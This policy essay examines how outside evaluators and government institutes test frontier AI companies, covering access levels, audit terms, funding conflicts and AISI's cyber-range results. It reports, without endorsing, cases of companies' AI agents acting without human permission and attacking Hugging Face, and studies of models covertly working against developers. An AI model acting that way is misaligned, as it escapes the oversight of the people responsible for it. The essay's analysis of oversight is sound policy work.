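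Scope is the easiest term of an evaluation to overlook, because a report on a narrow question can look thorough. If a company asks an evaluator whether a model can help design a virus, even an excellent answer may reveal nothing about whether the company monitors the agents its own staff use. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its information security, internal use of models and how managers make safety decisions.

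Evaluators' right to publish can be narrow. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI chose to publish excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. Evaluators could use their work for research, but needed written approval before publishing it. "Confidential information" covered their own work and the terms of the contract, so an evaluator might not have been free to explain what it couldn't discuss. OpenAI's stated reasons for requiring approval were confidentiality and factual accuracy. It also told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that anyone could test a released model and publish without permission. Results on unreleased models needed approval, and a government setting conditions for a model's release would want those results.

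Outside reviewers sometimes publish harsh conclusions. METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Evaluators also need the freedom to give no verdict. *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's list of its assessments, records that Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. A public refusal makes it harder for a company to present an inconclusive examination as a pass.

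### Levels of access

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort access into three levels so that companies and evaluators can mean the same thing by "access."

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Where it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: evaluators send queries and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
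| AL2 | Grey-box: evaluators also see some of the model's internal activity | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: evaluators see all of the internals and can train the model further | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

Grey-box access can include log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each word. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only read answers needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can calculate that 0.1% probability from a single query, provided they know which wording to look for. White-box access also lets them train away the model's refusals, so they can find out what someone who stole the model could do with it.

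Charnock and colleagues treat time as a separate part of access, ranging from none before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators with more time can debug a faulty test and repeat it, which reduces both false alarms and missed dangers, so companies benefit too.

The three levels also help in interpreting the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which asks companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access without defining the term. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to what the code calls "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. If they are right, a company could meet the lowest of these standards while giving evaluators minimal information and no view of the model's internals.

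Deeper access carries risks for the company. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, evaluators who work with several developers may carry know-how from one to another, and staff have to spend time supervising visitors. Evaluators are also targets for hackers. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries, such as supervised reading rooms, temporary accounts and logs of every file an evaluator opens. That seems right for documents, but the methods are less reassuring for a version of the model that answers any request, because a single misuse could do harm.

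### Levels of assurance

Access levels describe what an evaluator gets to work with. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how far a reader can rely on an audit's conclusion.

AAL-1 matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and assess the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, but consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. Only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

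Suppose a developer claims to monitor every agent that its staff use. An auditor at AAL-1 might accept the claim and test whether the monitoring works. At AAL-2, the auditor might also compare the claim with logs and interviews. To rule out deception, the auditor would have to show that no agents ran outside the logs, which could mean accounting for all of the company's computing power. Until somebody can do that, officials can rely on a clean audit only if they separately judge that the company didn't set out to mislead its auditors.

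An evaluation can rank high on one scale and low on the other. A company might give evaluators full access to one model's internals (AL3) to test the model's knowledge of biology, but they would still know too little about the company for an AAL-2 audit. Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and they want the conclusion to lapse automatically when an assumption stops being true, for example because the company has changed the model.

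*Frontier AI Auditing* has several authors who work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and who would gain from more demand for them. However, Bommasani and Casper, who were on opposite sides of the 2024 dispute about evidence-based policy, are both authors, although not every author endorses every claim.

Giving outside evaluators good terms does not make up for weak tests. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says it is very hard to ensure results hold outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, adds that evaluations get less accurate as they move from single models to groups of agents.

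### Three examinations in 2026

The three best-documented examinations of 2026 had very different terms.

| | Frontier Risk Report, May | Hugging Face investigation, August | OpenAI's agreements, 16 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR | METR and Redwood Research | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce, Goodfire |
| Scope | Agents used inside four companies | One attack by OpenAI's agents | A separate task for each evaluator |
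| Access | The companies' most capable internal models, with their written reasoning, and non-public information | Internal records of the attack | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Time | A one-month assessment window | Six days on site | From six weeks (Transluce) to four months (Apollo) |
| Publication | No company veto, but redaction and silent exit | Same day as OpenAI's own report | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |

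The two finished examinations found, broadly, that companies' own agents could act without human permission or had already done so.

In the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and, after the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. This was a gain for METR, but in June OpenAI's communications and legal teams again had to approve METR's write-up of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation.

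The weakest term allowed a company to leave at any point before approving the use of its information, without METR revealing that it had taken part. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined and left. Suppose half of the companies that enter such a scheme have a serious problem, and that 60% of those leave quietly, compared with 10% of the others. Then only 31% of the remaining companies have a serious problem, and the industry looks safer than it is. Publishing the list of participants at the start would prevent this with little effort, though some companies might then refuse to join.

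METR discloses the other compromises it made. It flagged a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies, partly because it needs good relations with them. METR stands by its conclusions, but the report would be little help to an official deciding which of the four companies needs attention first.

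The Hugging Face investigation had a narrower scope and much less time. According to Mother Jones, two METR employees and a Redwood researcher first had two days at OpenAI, and return visits brought the total to six. That gave them at most 18 working days between them, enough to read about 1,700 files if they worked eight-hour days and spent five minutes on each file. There was far more material than that, so they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, or missed key details.

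OpenAI and the outside researchers published their reports together on 26 August (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). This let readers compare the two accounts before either became the accepted one. Six days of access was also much better than none for an attack that was already public, since no outsider could otherwise have read the agents' records. But the investigators could study only an incident that OpenAI had already found, and they had no mandate to look for others.

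### OpenAI's pledge and its November agreements

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Anthropic had just made a similar promise. The agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November were the first test of Altman's promise.

OpenAI gave each of the four organisations a separate job. Apollo's team of six will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will review the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training.

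OpenAI says assessors will receive some of the same resources as its own researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, wrote that it had chosen the tools and models most important for assessing key safety claims. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that the company expects to deepen the arrangements over time. The company also has to protect its secrets and secure its models, and giving four organisations unrestricted access would be a serious risk.

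Critics mainly complain that assessors have too little freedom to look around the company. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but a worried engineer is unlikely to come forward if the company will be told first.

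The projects are also narrow in scope. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's task is narrower than METR had proposed. The blog thezvi welcomed the agreements as a start but objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. It also reports that Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI uses, and that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Goodfire's project therefore looks more like technical help than an audit, although the company will publish some of what it learns.

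Access to Slack matters more for some questions than for others. Apollo can test whether training rewarded a model for deceiving people by examining the training data and the model itself, so it would lose little without staff messages. Those messages might be the best evidence, though, of whether managers overruled a safety team before a release. OpenAI's defence is therefore reasonable for the projects it chose, but it chose projects that mostly don't need the access Altman promised. Judging by their published terms, the agreements do not meet his pledge.

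Apollo did get good terms on redaction. OpenAI can remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Readers will at least know that something is missing, which the 2025 contracts did not guarantee.

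The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its "diverse engagement with external testing". Having many evaluators is a good sign, but four evaluators who each examine a narrow area can still miss problems that lie outside all four areas.

### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

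Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He wrote that talking to METR was his job, and he believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). Balesni says the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing its intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, access she had once needed for work and had tried to have removed. The three published a letter asking OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and warning that their dismissals had frightened former colleagues.

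OpenAI says it dismissed the three researchers for violating clear policies on handling sensitive information, not for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR each had violated the policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader at OpenAI wrote in a memo that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI described a "breach of trust" without giving details. METR declined to comment.

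The public evidence doesn't establish which account is right. OpenAI has not published the violations. It also has not made clear whether it told the three researchers what the additional breach was, according to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* on the blog thezvi. The company may have legal reasons for saying little about former staff, and the researchers have an obvious interest in being seen as punished for their principles.

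Employees can't help an evaluator much if they don't know what they are allowed to share. A written list of what they can share, agreed before the examination starts, would protect honest staff and make a real leak easier to prove. An evaluator could also ask the company for a confidential written explanation if it dismisses anyone who served as a contact, whether during the examination or within a year afterwards.

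### Where Anthropic's pledge stands

On paper, Anthropic has so far offered one outside evaluator broader access than OpenAI has. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, promised on 12 September to let independent evaluators work inside the company. In October Anthropic announced that six METR employees would get access similar to its own risk assessment team's. Anthropic's staff can share nearly everything with them except user data, legal material and details of how the models are built, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic can't forbid publication, but it can require redactions in a few predefined categories.

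A short list of categories does not guarantee a readable report, as Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's assessment of its research speed showed. Anthropic was also talking to other evaluators and planned to divide them into three tiers, with evaluators in some tiers needing permission to publish. An official should therefore ask which tier a report came from before assuming it was produced under the pledge.

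For another part of the work, Anthropic chose a very different partner, the consulting firm Accenture. On 18 September it announced that Accenture would evaluate its models and try to make them misbehave, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years (AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, but says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

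### Who pays and who chooses

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. Enron's collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions.

An auditor doesn't have to be unusually greedy to behave like this. Suppose an evaluator expects $20 million of future work from a developer, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing it by 40 percentage points. The harsh report would then cost the evaluator an expected $8 million. If outsiders would discover a dishonestly mild report only one time in ten, the penalty for writing one would have to exceed $80 million to outweigh that loss. The problem may be worse in AI than in accounting, because accountants have detailed standards that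 others can later use to check their work, while two honest AI evaluators can disagree about which test to run.

Accenture's other business with Anthropic weakens its independence as an evaluator. In December 2025, the two companies formed a joint business group to help large firms adopt Claude. On the day their evaluation arrangement was announced, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter on what makes an embedded evaluator independent. They wrote that evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies. Accenture may still do careful technical work, but its reports should count for less until someone else has checked them.

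METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. It relies on donations, and refuses any from employees of frontier AI companies or made at their direction. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments raised over six months, which is about one twenty-eighth of what Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest. Donors could hardly fund examinations of every developer on that scale.

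Refusing fees does not make METR fully independent. METR accepts significant amounts of free model use from the companies, and it could publish what this is worth. It also needs their permission for access, which gives it a reason to avoid offending them even when they pay it nothing. Critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser, question its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's funding rules address the financial part of that criticism, but they can't remove friendships or the prospect of a job. Brundage and colleagues suggest compulsory disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for people who move between evaluators and developers.

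Paying an evaluator and choosing one are separate powers, and a company can give up the second while keeping the first.

| Who pays | Who appoints | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | The company | Plenty of money, quickly | A harsh report may end the contract |
| Donors | The evaluator and the company agree | No fee to lose | The company can still refuse access |
| A pooled industry fund | The fund | Companies can't pick a lenient evaluator | The industry may influence the fund's rules |
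| Government | A public body | It can tie the examination to a legal duty | Budgets and priorities change with politics |

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund to which each company would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so one that spends $100 billion would pay $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, select and pay the evaluators, and rotate them after a set period. They want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to provide the initial money, so the non-profit's rules would need protection from its donors' influence.

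An experiment in pollution auditing supports taking the choice of evaluator away from the company. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports the experiment, run with the state regulator, which changed this for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and other teams repeated some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

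The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment and how much from the repeat measurements. It is also easier to repeat a measurement of smoke than one of a model's tendency to deceive. Still, a funder of AI evaluations could copy most of the design by assigning evaluators at random from a list of qualified candidates, paying them a fixed fee, and having a second team repeat a tenth of the tests.

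### Audit laws and the White House Accord

In late September 2026 President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. The companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices, according to NPR.

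OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. That is plausible, because the accord demands little. A company can keep a promise to have an auditor and still decide which questions the auditor may ask. The accord is useful mainly because six companies have publicly accepted that outsiders should check their safety work, which will make it harder for them to oppose a law requiring such checks.

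A statute could set the terms instead of leaving them to negotiation. California's SB 53 does not require an outside examination, but the federal FRONTIER Act would. As Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* described it in July, the act would require an annual independent compliance audit of larger frontier developers, and the very largest would also have to retain an independent verifier. A compliance audit checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, which OpenAI's four agreements do not cover. The audit is less useful if the framework requires little. The word "retain" suggests that the developer would hire the verifier, as Enron hired its own auditor.

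State legislators have worked on other parts of the problem. Illinois has taken up independent audits in SB 315. In California, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence in some injury lawsuits. That defence would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier, so the scheme would depend on the attorney general's willingness to remove lenient ones. AB 1405, from the same year, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

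Brundage and colleagues want a national body to supervise AI auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after Enron's collapse. The new body would be a non-profit with power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation, while the government kept final approval of its standards. The law that created the accounting board also barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit. Legislators could copy that ban now, before contracts that combine auditing and consulting become common in the AI audit market.

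### Minimum terms

An official who relies on an outside examination, or writes a law requiring one, could insist on at least the following terms. Any reader of the report can see some of the signs of failure, but the official would have to ask the evaluator about the rest.

| Term | Minimum | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The evaluator can add questions, and at least one covers whether the company follows its own safety rules | The report covers only questions that the company proposed |
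| Access | The level matches the decision, with AL3 where a release depends on the result | The evaluator repeats the company's statements without having checked them |
| Interviews | The evaluator chooses whom to interview, and staff can approach it in confidence | Everyone interviewed came from the company's list |
| Time | At least 20 working days, and longer for a whole company | The evaluator ran each test once, or left most of the records to AI agents |
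| Payment | A fixed fee from a fund or public body, or no fee, with no other business between the two | The evaluator also sells the company consulting, or won't disclose its ties |
| Appointment | Someone other than the company selects the evaluator and rotates it | The company replaces its evaluator soon after a harsh report |
| Redaction | Only in categories fixed in advance, with each gap marked and the full text given to a regulator | The conclusions are public but most of the evidence for them is missing |
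| Publication | No company veto, and a deadline for comments on accuracy | The report appears late, or only as a summary in the company's system card |
| Exit | The list of participants is public from the start | Nobody can say how many companies began the process |
| Protection of staff | A written list of what employees may share | A contact person loses their job and the evaluator never learns why |

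## Testing models inside government

Even with all these terms, a private evaluator could still lack things that a government has, such as secret intelligence about who is planning an attack. State testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, now CAISSI), are government bodies that evaluate AI models. The EU's AI Office can also test models to enforce the AI Act.

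### What a government tester adds and lacks

If a model gives a long answer to a question about nuclear weapons, most of the answer may be in textbooks. The danger depends on whether it includes a detail that has held back other countries' programmes. People without a security clearance, including most of the developer's staff, can't know which detail that is. CAISI's agreements with developers allow it to test models in classified settings with experts from across the government. Developers also frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

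A state institute is publicly funded, so it doesn't need fees from developers. It can also reach ministers more easily. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the UK's communications intelligence agency.

Neither AISI nor CAISI can compel a company to hand over a model. AISI also offers much less pay than a frontier developer can, though the salaries it has advertised for technical staff, up to about £145,000 a year, are generous for the civil service.

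| | UK AISI | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Test frontier models and advise the government | Act as industry's main government contact for testing and research | Enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
| Staff | More than three times CAISI's | Small, with departures in 2026 | More than 125 in 2025, across all its work |
| Yearly budget | About $80 million to $90 million | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan | Part of the Commission's budget |
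| Basis of access | Voluntary | Voluntary agreements | Legal power, backed by fines |
| Publication | Regular results on named models | Guidance, but no model assessments since June 2026 | Limited by a duty to protect trade secrets |

The UK figure is an inference from two comparisons between AISI's funding and CAISI's. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer also counts half of a two-year loan, for a CAISI total of $15 million, and puts AISI's funding at almost six times that.

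AISI also seems to find more vulnerabilities than CAISI. Transformer points out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported its findings in secret, though, which weakens this evidence.

The AI Office is the only one of the three that is also a regulator. A company that shows it a half-finished model may risk a fine as well as the embarrassment it would risk with AISI. Companies therefore have reason to be more open with AISI, though the AI Office can insist on openness. In 2025 the Commission also invited bids worth about €9 million for outside help with evaluating risks, so private firms may do part of the government's testing.

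### The US agreements from 2024 to 2026

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST. In August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after public release. The Trump administration turned the institute into CAISI in 2025 and renegotiated both agreements to reflect its priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

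On 5 May 2026, NIST announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Later that month the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, removed a section of its website about the three new agreements and gave no explanation. The removal doesn't show that the agreements ended, and two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that its testing continued.

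Executive Order 14409, of 2 June, gave the intelligence services the leading role. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The order does not name CAISI, but it requires consultation with the Commerce Department through NIST's director. It provides for developers to voluntarily give the government 30 days of access to a model before releasing it to other "trusted partners", who may get it before the public does. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis.

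A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order. The evidence for this directive is weaker than the evidence for the agreements and the order, which official documents confirm. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes that the Journal relied on unnamed sources. The order's text does not forbid publication. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", but his source for the directive was the Journal's article.

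Later events fit the Journal's account. Congress began asking in August why CAISI was not publishing its research, and CAISI was still not publishing it in November, according to AP. It did, however, develop the October guidance on AI incidents with the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The main thing the public has lost is CAISI's assessments of particular models.

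### Ten attempts at a simulated network

AISI still publishes such assessments, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, is a good example of what a minister might receive. AISI built a simulated corporate network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI gave Anthropic's model access to the network, told it to attack, and let it use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed them even once.

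Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its three successful attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

Ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty about the model's true success rate. The 95% interval runs from 6.7% to 65.2%. If the true rate were 6.7%, a model would succeed three or more times in ten only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 65.2%, three or fewer successes would be equally rare. The table gives the same calculation for Opus 4.6 and for a newer version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in May, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

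| Model | Finished | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap of at least three successes between them would still occur about 26% of the time, so the increase from three to six is poor evidence of improvement by itself. The newer version also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished it before, which makes a real improvement more likely.

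AISI could narrow the interval by running the test more times. It would need about 80 attempts to estimate a 30% success rate to within 10 percentage points. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 80 attempts at the full token budget would cost $80,000. AISI could afford that occasionally, but it would be a lot to spend on every test of every model version, especially for an institute with CAISI's budget.

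How much the uncertainty matters to a minister depends on whether an attacker can keep trying. Even at a true success rate of 6.7%, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. At 30%, the chance would be 97%. If the attacker can fail without consequences, the minister should worry at either rate. But if the first failed attempt alerts the defenders and they lock the attacker out, the success rate of a single attempt matters a great deal.

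The simulated network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Suppose real defenders had a 5% chance of catching the intruder at each step. The chance of getting through all 32 steps unnoticed would be 0.95³², or about 19%, and a 30% success rate would fall to about 6%. The 5% is invented, and a model that expected defenders might act more stealthily, but the calculation shows how much the success rate on a real network could differ from the published one.

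AISI concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them, and that it cannot say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. A minister would also need to know how many hospitals and local councils have networks like the simulated one. The test can't establish this, but the National Cyber Security Centre, AISI's partner in government, could help to find out. The test also doesn't show how easily criminals could get hold of the model. In April, Anthropic allowed only about 40 organisations to use it, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

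The model's failures are also easy to misread. In April, Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure was weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial ones. The result might still have reassured a minister responsible for power stations. The newer version finished the simulation a month later. AISI had also expected performance to keep improving with a larger token budget.

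Sceptics argue that people have exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports their argument that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks, and that GPT-5.5's launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is fair evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but weaker evidence about the longer run, since attackers need time to learn to use a new tool.

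AISI can at least compare models fairly. It has run the same cyber tests since 2023, as Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* notes. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, although AISI doesn't know whether this was a one-off jump, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

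A minister could use this evidence to justify paying for software updates, access controls and logging in public bodies, which is roughly what AISI advises. Those measures are worthwhile even if the true success rate is near the bottom of the interval. The evidence would not justify telling the public that the model could shut down the national grid.

### Countries without a frontier developer

Most governments have no frontier developer under their jurisdiction, but their citizens use the models and their systems are exposed to attack, as Australia's health website was.

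Governments can most easily start with open-weight models. They can download one, run it on rented computers and examine its internals without asking anyone. CAISI has done this with models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and published its findings, including serious security weaknesses, in September 2025 and May 2026. A smaller country could run similar tests. It would learn less about the most capable models, which are mostly closed. But open models tend to reach similar capabilities later, so the tests would give some warning of what will soon be freely available.

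A country can also test in its own languages, which foreign institutes are unlikely to do well. Developers train and check their safeguards mostly in English, and a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. In 2025 Singapore led a joint exercise in which institutes from several countries tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They found the safeguards somewhat weaker outside English. Such tests are fairly cheap. If a model gives harmful answers to 2% of prompts in English and 5% in a local language, about 600 prompts in each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It is harder to find people who know both the language and the subject well enough to judge the answers.

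Sharing results costs even less, and AISI and CAISI already have an agreement to share research and testing. But a government that relies on another's results needs the token budget, the number of attempts and the model version as well as the headline score. Without them, it could not have done any of the calculations above. It also risks losing the results if the other government changes its mind, as happened in June 2026 to foreign officials who had relied on CAISI's reports about particular models.

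Several countries could instead fund a joint institute. Twenty governments paying $1 million each would give it twice CAISI's yearly allocation. Together they might get access that none could get alone, for example by agreeing to buy AI services only from developers that submit their models for testing. But a joint institute would have little classified knowledge, because few governments would share secrets with 19 others. Developers would also worry about 20 governments seeing their unreleased models. A small permanent staff and strict limits on what the institute passes to its members would partly address that concern.

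Export controls could still cut off foreign testers' access to US models. The US government imposed such controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in 2026, so a foreign tester may need permission from the US government as well as from the company. Export controls are much less likely to cut off a government's access to open-weight models it has already downloaded.

### Secrecy, politics and goodwill

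Critics of government testing can draw most of their case from CAISI. Its assessments of models are no longer public, the NSA's benchmark is classified, and the White House has not yet published its framework for voluntary testing.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network would help attackers. Senator Budd's letter praises the NSA's expertise but asks for more openness. AISI published the tested model's success rate, token budget and main limitations without giving attackers instructions, so the need to protect sensitive details is a poor reason to withhold a whole report.

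Politics has also affected who runs CAISI. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. He had come from Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon, and Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards the company. Having a recent Anthropic employee test the company's rivals was a legitimate worry, but recusal rules could have dealt with it. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned a few months later, and NIST's head has been acting director since.

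In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. Two former officials then told AP that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to please the tech industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money. AISI is close to the prime minister too, but this is less worrying because outsiders can compare AISI's published results with what ministers decide.

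Better access to the White House would at least address another complaint, that the people in charge ignore CAISI. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government's export controls took the model offline, but Transformer found that the tests had little influence on the decision. Presidential advisers and business leaders mattered more.

Testers in both countries depend on companies to supply models, which is a problem because a developer that dislikes a finding can send its next model late or not at all. A tester who knows this may soften a report. Executive Order 14409 rules out using its provisions to create a compulsory licence or clearance, so CAISI can't rely on the order to make developers submit their models.

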